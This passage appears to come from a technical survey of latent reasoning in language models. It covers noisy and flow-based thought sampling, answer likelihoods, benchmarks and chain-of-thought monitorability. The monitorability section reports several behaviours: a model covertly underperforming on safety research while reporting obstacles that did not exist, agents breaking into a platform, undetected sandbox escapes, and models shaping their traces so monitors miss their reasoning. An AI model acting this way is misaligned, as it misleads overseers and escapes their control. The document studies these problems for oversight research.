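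Baek and colleagues also varied the noise. When it had a mean of zero, GRAM still solved 96.0% of the Sudokus in 20 runs, but its N-Queens accuracy fell to 62.1%. When they kept the mean and removed the random part, GRAM solved nothing on either task, so replacing each perturbation with its average doesn't produce a working deterministic version. Random starting states helped TRM less than learned noise helped GRAM. With 20 runs and a vote, TRM reached 91.2% on Sudoku and 71.4% on N-Queens.

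### Choosing among noisy runs

Sghaier and colleagues' Probabilistic TRM (PTRM) adds Gaussian noise to a trained TRM's latent state at each segment, with no further training. It runs the model $K$ times in parallel and returns the answer with the highest halting score. With $K = 100$, this raised accuracy from 87.3% to 98.75% on Sudoku-Extreme and from 62.6% to 91.2% on a set of pencil puzzles.

On one puzzle that TRM had failed, 8 of 100 noisy runs found the correct grid. Suppose the true rate is 8% per run, the halting score always ranks the correct grid first, and all the failed runs give the same wrong grid. The probability that the system returns the correct grid then depends almost entirely on how it chooses:

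| What the system returns | Probability of the correct grid |
|---|---|
| The result of a single run | 0.08 |
| The highest-scoring of 5 runs | 0.34 |
| The highest-scoring of 25 runs | 0.88 |
| The highest-scoring of 100 runs | 0.9998 |
| The most common of 100 runs | practically zero |

A plain average over the noise gives 0.08, which is correct only for a system that uses one run. In general, let $F(s)$ be the probability that a run scores below $s$. If the runs are independent and no two scores tie, the answer likelihood of the whole system is

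$$p_K(y \mid x) = K\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[\hat{y} = y]\, F(s)^{K-1}\big],$$

where $\hat{y}$ and $s$ are the answer and score from one run. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\hat{y} = y]$ is 1 when the run gives $y$ and 0 otherwise. The factor $F(s)^{K-1}$ is the chance that all the other runs score lower.

Selection can also make a fairly common answer almost impossible. If 10% of runs give some answer, but always with a score near the median, the probability of selecting it from 100 runs is about $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.5^{99}$, or $10^{-29}$. An evaluator who estimated this probability from how often single runs gave the answer would overestimate it by 28 orders of magnitude.

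The choice of rule also made a large difference in Sghaier and colleagues' tests. On their validation puzzles, with 100 runs each, the highest-scoring answer was right 94.6% of the time, the most common answer 86.2% and a random pick 80.0%. On 16×16 N-Queens, the most common of 20 answers was right for 43.1% of boards, compared with 48.1% for plain TRM. Valid runs produce many solutions, while invalid runs often give the same answer. On mazes, however, the most common answer was right more often than the highest-scoring one (87.0% versus 84.5%).

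An early-stopping version of PTRM returns the first answer whose score passes a threshold. It matched the full version's accuracy on the validation puzzles with about a twentieth of the computation, but its answer likelihoods would generally differ because a later run might have scored higher. GRAM's majority vote also changes its answer likelihoods, because it picks the most common answer across runs.

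### NF-CoT: exact densities for sampled thoughts

Tu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows*, give a language model continuous thoughts that it can sample and score much as it does words. Their system, NF-CoT, uses a *normalizing flow*, a reversible function that turns simple noise into more complicated data.

In one dimension, a flow might draw $z$ from a standard Gaussian and output $u = \mu + \sigma z$. Given $u$, we can recover $z = (u - \mu)/\sigma$. The density of $u$ is the density of $z$ divided by $\sigma$, because the function spreads the same probability over a length $\sigma$ times greater. In many dimensions, the stretching factor is the determinant of a matrix of derivatives, which usually takes a lot of computation. If each coordinate of $u$ depends only on the same coordinate of $z$ and the ones before it, the matrix is triangular and its determinant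 is the product of its diagonal entries.

Training NF-CoT takes written solutions and goes through these steps:

1. An encoder compresses a written solution into 64 vectors.
2. A few invertible layers reshape the vectors into 64 thoughts that are easier to predict.
3. The language model reads the question and the earlier thoughts, and it outputs a mean and a variance for each next thought.
4. Training increases the density of the thoughts and the probability of the answer that follows them.

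In use, only the language model runs. It samples 64 thoughts one after another and then writes the answer.

Tu and colleagues trained NF-CoT from Qwen3-8B-Base and tested it on five sets of Python problems. Its average pass rate was 68.8%, up from 55.8% for the base model. On the four sets where they also report ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, NF-CoT averaged 80.0% and ordinary fine-tuning 67.5%. On LiveCodeBench, the hardest set, NF-CoT solved 23.7% of the problems, while the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro solved 38.7%.

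For one run with thoughts $u_1, \dots, u_{64}$ and answer $y$, the joint density is exact:

$$p(u, y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{64} \mathcal{N}\big(u_i;\, \mu_i, \sigma_i^2\big) \times \prod_{j} p(y_j \mid x, u, y_{<j}).$$

But the answer likelihood is

$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(u, y \mid x)\, du,$$

and the flow doesn't solve this integral. When Tu and colleagues write of exact likelihoods, they mean the likelihoods of the thoughts. NF-CoT is in the same position as a model that writes out its reasoning, where the probability of one trace with one answer is also exact.

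In a simple example, a model has one thought with one coordinate, drawn from a standard Gaussian. It answers "12" with probability 0.9 if the coordinate is above −0.524, which happens 70% of the time, and with probability 0.2 otherwise. The likelihood of "12" is then 0.69, as in the two-trace example. If the model draws the thought $u = 0$, the density of this thought is 0.399 and its joint density with "12" is $0.399 \times 0.9 = 0.359$. Both densities can be computed exactly, but neither is the answer likelihood. Computing that requires integrating over the thought, which is easy to do with a grid for one coordinate. Even if each of the 64 thoughts had only one coordinate, though, a grid with just two points per thought would need $2^{64}$ evaluations, or about $10^{19}$.

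Unlike the joint probability of a written trace and an answer, the joint density doesn't give a lower bound on the answer likelihood. The joint probability can't exceed that likelihood, but a density can exceed even 1, the maximum for any probability. If the thought's standard deviation were 0.01 instead of 1, for example, its peak density would be about 40.

Reinforcement learning needs only the joint density, because it adjusts how likely the model is to repeat the thoughts and answers it sampled. Tu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with passed unit tests as the reward, to raise NF-CoT's average pass rate to 70.1%.

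### Other designs

Any system that draws each continuous thought from a Gaussian with a computed mean and variance has a tractable density over those thoughts, although Tu and colleagues credit NF-CoT with a density that earlier work lacked. GRAM and at least two other language-model systems draw thoughts this way. The first of the two, *ReGuLaR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), turns written solutions into images during training and uses an image encoder's output to guide the latent states. Like GRAM, it trains with a variational lower bound.

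The other comes from *Latent Thought Flow* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The point at which this model stops thinking is also random. Its training aims to make the model produce each chain of thoughts with a probability proportional to its reward. The reward rises with the quality of the answer and falls with the length of the chain. Compared with two strong latent reasoning systems, one of them ReGuLaR, it improved accuracy by 9.5% and shortened the reasoning by 27.2% on average. The training method avoids the intractable integral over all chains that matching the rewards exactly would require, but computing the answer likelihood still requires a different integral.

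Luo and colleagues keep the Gumbel noise of soft tokens but vary its strength. They add more noise where the model is less certain and reduce it as training goes on.

Randomness can also come from the order of the layers. *Random Recursive Models* (Mohamud and Ravanelli, 2026) picks one of a few layers at random for each step of the loop. Its maze model makes 16 picks from two layers, which allows $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ equally likely sequences, few enough to run them all. Sequences that begin the same way can share those first steps, so an exact answer likelihood would take about as much computation as 8,200 ordinary runs. The Sudoku model makes 672 picks, and $2^{672}$ is about $10^{202}$, so its likelihoods have to be estimated by sampling.

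Some systems need noise only in training. Coconut's thoughts have no probabilities for reinforcement learning to adjust. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supplies them using dropout, which switches off randomly chosen activations. The method runs each step several times with different dropout, fits a Gaussian to the results and uses the Gaussian's density in training. This density is only an approximation, since the thoughts don't come from a Gaussian.

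You and colleagues then measured accuracy with dropout switched off, which makes the trained models deterministic and their answer likelihoods exact. Average accuracy over three sets of school maths problems rose by 0.1 to 2.7 points across four models. The gains were mostly larger, at 0.9 to 6.4 points, when the models kept dropout on and made eight attempts per problem. A developer can therefore train with noise and deploy without it, but loses some of the benefit.

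| Design | What is random | What is exact | What needs estimating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | A learned perturbation at each high-level update | The density of one run's noise | How often the noise leads to the answer, or how often the answer wins the vote |
| PTRM | Noise of fixed strength at every segment | The answer and score for one draw of noise | How often the answer gets the highest score |
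| NF-CoT | 64 thoughts and the answer tokens | The joint density of thoughts and answer | The average over thoughts |
| Latent Thought Flow | The thoughts, their number and the answer tokens | The joint density, including the decision to stop | The average over chains of every length |
| ReGuLaR | The thoughts | The joint density of thoughts and answer | The average over thoughts |
| Randomized soft tokens | The weights in each average of embeddings | The answer's probability after one draw of noise | The average over draws |
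| Random Recursive Models | The layer at each step | The probability of each sequence of layers | The average over sequences, unless there are few |
| Coconut trained with dropout | Dropout, in training only | The answer likelihood, once dropout is off | Nothing |

### Whether continuous thoughts make the average easier to estimate

Some indirect evidence suggests that the integral over continuous thoughts is easier to estimate than the sum over written traces. No published comparison seems to measure both for similar models.

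When an evaluator averages $p(y \mid x, u)$ over sampled thoughts $u$, the error depends on how much this probability varies between runs, however many coordinates $u$ has. Suppose an answer's likelihood is 0.7. If $p(y \mid x, u)$ is spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, a single run usually gets within 10% of the true value. If it is always 0 or 1, the same precision takes 43 runs. Similarly, for written reasoning, Tang and colleagues' lower bound on the log-likelihood is tight when every possible trace gives the answer the same probability.

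The best evidence that continuous thoughts vary less in their effect comes from a test of NF-CoT. Tu and colleagues sampled thoughts for each problem in a coding benchmark, added noise to them and decoded the program greedily. At the highest noise level, the thoughts had a cosine similarity of only 0.116 to the originals, but the pass rate fell only from 86.0% to 83.6%. If correctness depends so little on the exact thoughts, a few runs should give a good estimate of how often NF-CoT solves a problem.

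The same test is discouraging if the goal is to find the likelihood of an exact string. Only 27.8% of the programs kept the same text at the highest noise level, so the thoughts strongly affect which program the model writes. The test also provides little evidence about rare answers, because it tracks correct programs, which the model writes most of the time.

Continuous thoughts are also fewer. NF-CoT's 64 thoughts stand in for written solutions of 385 tokens on average. This could help importance sampling, where the estimate from $N$ thoughts drawn from a proposal distribution $q$ is

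$$\hat{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{p(u^{(n)} \mid x)}{q(u^{(n)} \mid x, y)}\, p(y \mid x, u^{(n)}).$$

*Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes this estimator for a language model with continuous latent variables. The estimate is unbiased, as *On the Asymptotics of Importance Weighted Variational Inference* (2025) notes, but Zhou and colleagues found the weights very noisy for long written traces.

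Even a short chain of thoughts can have noisy weights, because each thought has many coordinates. The ideal proposal is the distribution of thoughts among runs that end in $y$. Suppose this is a Gaussian over 64 thoughts of 100 coordinates each, and the actual proposal's mean is off by 0.05 standard deviations in every coordinate. The relative variance of a single draw's weight is then $e^{6400 \times 0.05^2} - 1 = e^{16} - 1$, or about 9 million. Reducing the relative error to 100% would take roughly that many draws.

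Continuous noise makes it easier to train a good proposal, since gradients can pass directly through the sampled values. GRAM already has a suitable one, the noise network that receives the correct answer during training. But that network was trained only on correct answers, so it may be bad at proposing noise that leads to a rare wrong answer.

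## What is lost when reasoning is not written in words

When a model reasons in latent states, the only record of how it reached an answer is a list of vectors. An ordinary reasoning model writes a trace, which overseers now use to catch misbehaviour. But traces leave out much of what drives a model's answers, so giving them up means losing an incomplete record of its reasoning.

### How overseers use written reasoning

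The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Usually, a second model checks the first. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), this monitor typically reviews both an agent's actions and the reasoning text the agent writes while planning them, so that the developer can stop the agent before it does harm.

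OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad runs it flags by the share of good runs it leaves alone. A monitor that flags 90% of bad runs and 5% of good ones scores $0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$, while one that flags every run scores zero because it leaves no good runs alone.

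Traces also help investigators after something has gone wrong. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside analysis of the incident, wrote that the work would have been much harder without traces.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, UK AISI and other organizations call reasoning in human language a unique opportunity for safety. They say that monitoring this reasoning is imperfect and misses some misbehaviour. They also warn that the opportunity may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Moving the reasoning into latent states would be about the most drastic such decision.

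Arike (2025), in *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning*, examines that risk in Huginn and Coconut and asks how many sequential reasoning steps each can take without producing readable text. Huginn has no clear theoretical limit if each token's loop starts from the previous token's final state. Arike finds it somewhat reassuring that Huginn's training sends gradients back through only the last eight rounds of the loop, which probably makes it hard for the model to learn complex hidden plans.

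### What traces already leave out

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, give a clear example of an incomplete trace. They trained four-layer models on puzzles made of statements such as "A is B", where the model has to say which of two items a starting item leads to. One model wrote out a proof before it answered. Rearranging links that weren't part of the proof changed both the model's first step and its final answer. The model chose its first step based partly on how many statements pointed into and out of each option. The proof couldn't show this because it consisted only of statements copied from the puzzle.

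OpenAI has seen a similar gap in a released model. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of sessions in which Astra abandoned working solutions or reported obstacles that didn't exist. In a coding test with matched tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items when the task was framed as safety research and about 16% when framed as capabilities research. In most of the sessions that first drew attention, the trace contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

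Stronger models also need to write less down. AISI had models answer maths problems without written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved only problems that would take the student six minutes or less. A monitor that reads only the trace could therefore miss a large amount of reasoning.

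OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to base models that predict text more accurately and to some changes in architecture. It also finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what its trace contains.

Models' control over their reasoning traces has grown quickly. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests, published with GPT-5.4, in which most models followed instructions about their traces less than 10% of the time. GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it several times, noted the mistake in its trace, and then used it four more times. By September 2026, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can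 explain how it ‘thinks’*. In some simulated attacks that succeeded, Astra wrote no trace.

None of this proves that models hide their reasoning in ordinary use, because AISI tested what they can leave out when explicitly told to and has no figures for how often they do so in practice. The Russian business magazine Инк also reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning traces were no better at evading monitors.

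Developers may also be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe extra training that rewards a model for traces that carry information about its output. This training improved monitorability in all three models they tried it on. The models' traces had become less monitorable, for instance because earlier training had compressed them.

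Another AISI test gives a rough idea of how well monitors work without any reasoning text. Models tried to escape from a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards refused to try in 64% of runs. It escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it did carry out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, so checking actions is still useful. But if a model reasoned entirely in latent states, monitors could check only its actions unless someone could read those states.

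### Reading a latent state

The simplest way to read a latent state is to apply the model's output layer to it. Hao and colleagues did this with Coconut on their logic puzzles, and one can do the same after each round of a looped model. This shows what the model would write if it stopped there, but a state can also hold information that only matters later.

Researchers can also look for structure in how the states move. Arike mentions that Huginn can rotate shapes in its latent space to calculate with numbers. Such a pattern helps researchers study the model, but a monitor needs something closer to a sentence to flag.

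PLaT, the system with a latent planner and a text decoder, comes closest to this. During training, the decoder must reproduce a written solution piece by piece from the latent states, so each state has to contain the information in its piece. The pieces don't always match complete equations, so a single state may decode into the end of one step and the start of the next.

The planner doesn't take the decoded text as input, so an overseer can decode a state repeatedly without affecting the reasoning. But the planner continues from the state itself, even if the decoded text misrepresents it. Each state also gives a probability distribution over texts, so decoding the same state twice can produce different texts.

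PLaT's readable states also came with lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested several methods on school maths, using a one-billion-parameter version of Llama. The first answer was right 36.2% of the time with PLaT, 50.0% with written reasoning and 54.6% with CODI, which has no decoder for its intermediate states.

Monitors can also work without a text decoder. Financial Express reports that OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring, which looks for warning signs in a model's internal vectors, as one alternative to relying only on visible reasoning.

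Such monitors might also work on models that reason in latent states, since those states are activations too. But the monitors would be harder to check. With an ordinary reasoning model, researchers can at least compare a monitor's findings with what the model wrote at that point.

### Testing whether a state affects the answer

An accurate reading of a hidden state doesn't show that the model used the information in it. With PLaT, one could test this by altering a state so that its decoded text changes from "3 × 60 = 180" to "3 × 60 = 240", then checking whether the final answer changes to match. If it didn't, the text would describe information that is in the state but doesn't affect the answer.

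Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, ran interventions of this kind on Coconut-style models. They trained four models with seven or eight billion parameters to solve logic puzzles using five latent thoughts, and compared them with versions that wrote out their reasoning. In one experiment, they gave the model the latent thoughts or written reasoning from one multiple-choice question while it answered another.

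| Model | Written reasoning: accuracy before and after the swap | Answers changed | Latent thoughts: accuracy before and after the swap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

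Using hidden-state thoughts from the wrong question barely affected accuracy, but using written reasoning from the wrong question lowered it to about the level of guessing for two of the models.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the models harmful requests. They trained a simple classifier to find the direction in the model's vectors that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, then pushed the vectors towards "harmless" to see whether the model would comply. For LLaMA 3 8B, this worked in 50% of cases when they altered the written reasoning and 5% when they altered the latent thoughts. For Qwen, the rates were much closer, at 11.9% and 9.6%.

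Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latent thoughts are placeholders and that the base model does the actual reasoning elsewhere. This seems too strong as a claim about latent reasoning in general. The models learned to use their thoughts on logic puzzles, but the swap test used exam questions, many of which depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. A written trace from another question probably also states a conclusion, which the model can copy. Swapping the latent thoughts changed between 8% and 23% of the answers, so they did have some effect. Accuracy stayed about the same because roughly as many answers became right as became wrong.

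Cheng and Zhang found a much stronger effect in the latent versions of their puzzle models. These had six latent steps and learned only from the puzzles and their answers, without written proofs. In one version, called the bottleneck model, the part that writes the answer sees the six latent states but not the puzzle. The test went like this:

1. Take a puzzle, and make a copy in which two links have traded destinations, so that the other candidate becomes the correct answer.
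2. Run the model on both puzzles and save the latent states.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but replace the state at one step with the state from the copy.
4. Let the model compute the remaining states and answer, then check whether it now gives the copy's answer.

Replacing an early state was enough to switch the answer when the changed links were near the start of the chain, but only later states had this effect when the links were further along. A model that follows the chain forward a few links at a time would be expected to show this pattern. For links at the fourth step of an eight-step chain, replacing a state raised the share of switched answers by up to 69.9 percentage points.

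Cheng and Zhang then removed all but 8 of the bottleneck model's 20 components from the latent steps. On puzzles longer than those in training, the reduced model agreed with the full one 90.9% of the time. When they removed those 8 components instead, agreement fell to 52.7%, about what guessing between two candidates would give.

A second latent version still had access to the puzzle while it answered. Cheng and Zhang compared its states with the stages of a forward search and found that they also matched fairly closely, but the transplants showed a much less clear pattern. Someone who had only read the states could easily have overestimated how much this version depended on a step-by-step search.

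This may also help explain Zhang and colleagues' results, since their models could see the question while answering and so could answer without using the thoughts. Forcing the answer to depend on the latent states seems like a good start for developers who want those states to be worth reading. However, the bottleneck model is tiny, and its puzzles have only two possible answers.

Exact likelihoods would make tests that swap hidden states more sensitive. Suppose a swap lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.95 to 0.55. With greedy decoding, the model still gives the same answer, so counting changed answers would miss the effect. If the remaining steps are deterministic, one scoring pass before the swap and one after it are enough to measure the full drop of 0.40.

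### Whether deployed models reason in hidden states

No widely deployed frontier model is known to do most of its reasoning in hidden states. GPT-6 Astra is the model most suspected of doing so. Two days before its release in September 2026, the news site The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, and that this could make some or all of its reasoning invisible.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to keep confused reporting from setting off a race towards unmonitorable models. He said that the computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is at most about twice as deep as in GPT-4. 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链* covers the report and the reply. A short loop would be compatible with Pachocki's limit, and Infobae notes that he didn't deny that OpenAI had used greater depth.

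Doubling the depth adds much less sequential computation than a long trace does. It gives each token the equivalent of one extra run through the original network. A trace of 1,000 tokens lets the model run 1,000 times in sequence before it answers, with each run building on the text so far. So when Astra writes a long trace, most of its sequential computation still passes through words that monitors can read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on how well this monitoring works, but it also reports a substantial decline in monitorability compared with earlier models.

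People disagree about whether looping caused that decline. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, thinks it didn't. He argues that stronger models need less written reasoning because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable for that reason. But OpenAI's November study finds that some architectural changes do improve reasoning without a written trace, so both explanations could be partly right.

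OpenAI denies that it made Astra's reasoning less visible on purpose, according to Al Bayan's *نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي.. الخصم والحكم!*, which relays an Axios report. Pachocki expects monitoring to become even harder. At Astra's launch, he promised that OpenAI would hold back further scaling if its ability to monitor alignment fell below a certain level, which he didn't specify, according to TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra*.

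Future models may not write less just because they can loop. Commenting on Arike's review, nostalgebraist argues that developers can combine latent and written reasoning to solve harder problems, so what matters is how much the best such model writes down. Arike replies that, among models with similar overall abilities, the safest is the one that can do the least without writing, because it is the least able to form a plan that nobody can read.

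If Astra does loop, it has some of the disadvantages of hidden reasoning without the exact answer likelihoods, because it still samples a trace.

### What a likelihood reveals and what a trace reveals

Suppose a model reviews code by answering "approve" or "reject", and it has a one-in-a-million probability of approving a particular dangerous program. If the model reasons deterministically in latent states, a single scoring pass gives this probability. If it writes out sampled reasoning instead, 10,000 traces for the same program have only about a 1% chance of including even one approval. The other traces may all look fine, because the model rejected the program in those runs.

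Checking the probability of a bad answer only works if the evaluator can name that answer in advance. This is easy when there are only two possible answers, but a long program could have far too many harmful versions to list and score. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning can flag a plan to steal a password even if nobody thought to test for it.

The probability of an answer does not show why a model would give it. Suppose a model has a 0.3 probability of approving a dangerous program. It may overlook the flaw, or it may notice the flaw and approve the program anyway. The probability is the same in both cases, but the first calls for better training in finding flaws and the second for an investigation. A written reasoning trace can help distinguish them, although it may omit or misrepresent the reason.

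But likelihoods can show which parts of a prompt matter. An evaluator could change one sentence, such as by describing the task as safety research, and measure how much the probability of a given answer changes. OpenAI had to run Astra on many tasks to find its gap between 10% and 16%. With exact likelihoods, an evaluator could measure a similar effect on one short answer to one prompt, without sampling noise.

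Such an effect is harder to explain. Marcus Williams, whose comments thezvi also quotes, sees no evidence that Astra's underperformance was strategic. He suggests a simpler explanation: the model treats such tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing openly. Astra's traces give this some support, since they rarely contained a decision to do worse, but some expressed a brief ethical doubt.

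## Accuracy and the distributions that deterministic reasoning cannot represent

In early results, deterministic latent reasoning did worse than written reasoning at arithmetic and better at some search puzzles. Both differences now look less fundamental. A more lasting limit may come from complexity theory. If efficient algorithms need random choices to approximate certain counts, then a model whose answer likelihoods can be computed efficiently can't sample evenly from some sets of solutions.

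### Benchmark results

Hao and colleagues made the best-known comparison in 2024, using GPT-2 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on ProntoQA and ProsQA, which are logic puzzles about made-up categories. In ProsQA, the model has to follow a graph of statements such as "every dax is a wug" to work out which of two categories an item belongs to.

| Test | No reasoning | Written reasoning | Coconut |
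|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 16.5% | 42.9% (25.0 tokens) | 34.1% (8.2 tokens) |
| ProntoQA | 93.8% | 98.8% (92.5 tokens) | 99.8% (9.0 tokens) |
| ProsQA | 76.7% | 77.5% (49.4 tokens) | 97.0% (14.2 tokens) |

Zou and colleagues base a theory on these 2024 figures. Choosing a token discards small errors but commits the model to a single path, while a latent state retains both the small errors and the alternative paths. They compare each model with an ideal explorer that gives every valid next step the same probability. As a model puts more of its probability on one step, its KL divergence from this ideal grows without limit. The proof assumes that written reasoning concentrates probability in this way. It also covers only one trace at a time, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that sampling several traces restores some exploration.

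The theory predicts that latent reasoning will struggle with precise calculation, but the evidence since 2024 is mixed. In tests by Wang, Peng and colleagues, for instance, CODI's latent reasoning beat written reasoning on school maths. Coconut's lower accuracy on GSM8K may therefore be due more to its training than to latent states themselves.

Looped language models have scored much higher. Ouro got about 79% on school maths, and Xu and Sato list it among looped models that compete with ordinary ones while using fewer parameters. But looped models usually write out their working in such tests too, so the scores don't show how well they would do answering directly.

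### Several paths in one latent state

The usual explanation for Coconut's success on ProsQA is *superposition*, meaning that one latent state holds several candidate paths at once. A continuous thought could in principle represent all the categories reachable in one step, then all those reachable in two, whereas a written step names only one category. Hao and colleagues saw signs of this when they decoded their model's thoughts into probabilities over categories.

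*Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning* (Gozeten, Ildiz et al., 2026) trains models to do this explicitly. In one task, the model must give each number in a list a plus or minus sign so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. For 2, 1 and 4, the best total is $-2 - 1 + 4 = 1$. After the first number, the running total is 2 or −2. After the second, it is −3, −1, 1 or 3. The training target for each intermediate step is an equal mixture of all the totals possible at that step, so the model doesn't have to choose a sign before it has computed the later sums. As in Soft Thinking, each continuous thought is an average of token embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities. No step before the answer is random, so the answer's likelihood can be computed exactly.

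With four numbers, this method solved 98.9% of the problems, compared with 92.6% for Coconut and 84.9% for written reasoning. On ProsQA, the figures were 93.4%, 90.0% and 68.5%. The models were very small, with two or four layers. The comparison favours the new method because its training targets come from a complete search, whereas the written-reasoning model was trained on only one correct path per problem.

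Gozeten and colleagues also varied how many paths the target mixed together and how many dimensions each embedding had:

| Paths in the target | 16 dimensions | 24 dimensions | 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5% | 70.4% | 84.9% |
| 4 | 64.2% | 88.3% | 99.0% |
| 8 | 67.4% | 95.8% | 99.1% |
| 16 | 55.3% | 96.6% | 98.9% |

With 16 dimensions, tracking all 16 paths was no better than tracking one.

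Superposition matters for answer likelihoods because it would let a single deterministic run replace the sum over traces. Gozeten and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their deterministic thoughts equal the average over all paths. A variant that samples $K$ tokens per step and averages them gives a noisy estimate of that average. But the table suggests that a vector can hold only a limited number of paths, and a long written trace has far more than 16 alternatives.

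It is also unclear whether Coconut uses superposition at all. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition*, trained GPT-2 on ProsQA with Coconut's method and got 99.0% with six thoughts. The same model still got 96.6% when they removed the thoughts and gave it only the question. When they decoded its states, the final answer was already the most likely category before the first thought and stayed so throughout. The model had apparently learned to find the answer in one pass and copy it through the thoughts. In Hao and colleagues' test, a GPT-2 trained to answer directly got only 76.7%, so most of Coconut's advantage on this task may come from its staged training rather than from the thoughts it uses when answering.

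Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did find superposition in small models that they trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles. A two-layer model reached 94.5% accuracy with latent thoughts and 13.8% without them, and its intermediate states gave substantial probability to several possible next steps. With 12 layers, accuracy was 61.6% with latent thoughts and 63.0% without. The larger models seem to have had enough capacity to learn shortcuts, which worked worse than the small model's search.

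Ordinary pretraining also works against superposition. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fed equal mixtures of random tokens into Qwen2-1.5B, the last layers settled on a few likely next tokens, however many tokens were in the mixture. In a copy with random weights, the predictions stayed uncertain. Their tests of Soft Thinking agree with Wu and colleagues' finding that one token dominates its mixtures. In QwQ-32B, replacing a mixture with its top token left the hidden states almost unchanged (cosine similarity 0.996). The study didn't test looped models, which may behave differently.

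### Problems that split into parallel parts

Xu and Sato give a sounder reason to expect latent reasoning to have an advantage. They represent a problem as a graph of small calculations, where each calculation uses the results of earlier ones. The graph's *size* is the number of calculations, and its *depth* is the length of the longest chain in which each calculation depends on the one before it.

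Suppose the task is to combine 64 elements with an operation like multiplication, where the grouping doesn't affect the result. Working from left to right takes 63 operations, one after another. Combining the elements in 32 pairs, then the results in 16 pairs, and so on, takes six rounds. A written step adds a single token, so written reasoning generally goes through the graph one calculation at a time, and the number of steps grows with the graph's size. A latent state can hold many intermediate results, so each round can do every calculation whose inputs are ready. The number of rounds then grows with the graph's depth, if the model is wide enough to store everything.

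Xu and Sato turn this into a theorem about circuits. The class $\mathsf{TC}^k$ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates and a depth proportional to $(\log n)^k$, where $n$ is the input size. The gates include majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. With about $(\log n)^k$ rounds, Coconut and looped models can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^k$. With the same number of written steps, a model can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^{k-1}$, because a constant-depth circuit can do the work of $\log n$ written steps. If deeper circuits of this kind can solve more problems than shallower ones, as most complexity theorists assume, then latent reasoning is strictly more powerful for the same number of steps.

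The experiments fit the theory well. For arithmetic and edit distance, the looped models solved problems of size 32, while the written-reasoning models solved problems of size 16.

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 group elements | 0.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Whether two points in a graph are connected | 95.8% | 99.0% | 88.2% | 100% |
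| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4% | 99.7% | 48.2% | 82.5% |
| Edit distance between two strings | 72.9% | 90.7% | 87.5% | 94.8% |

Six loops were enough for 100% accuracy on the group task, matching the six rounds of pairing. One loop takes more arithmetic than one written step because it reprocesses the whole sequence. Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time is still similar, because generating a token leaves much of the hardware idle.

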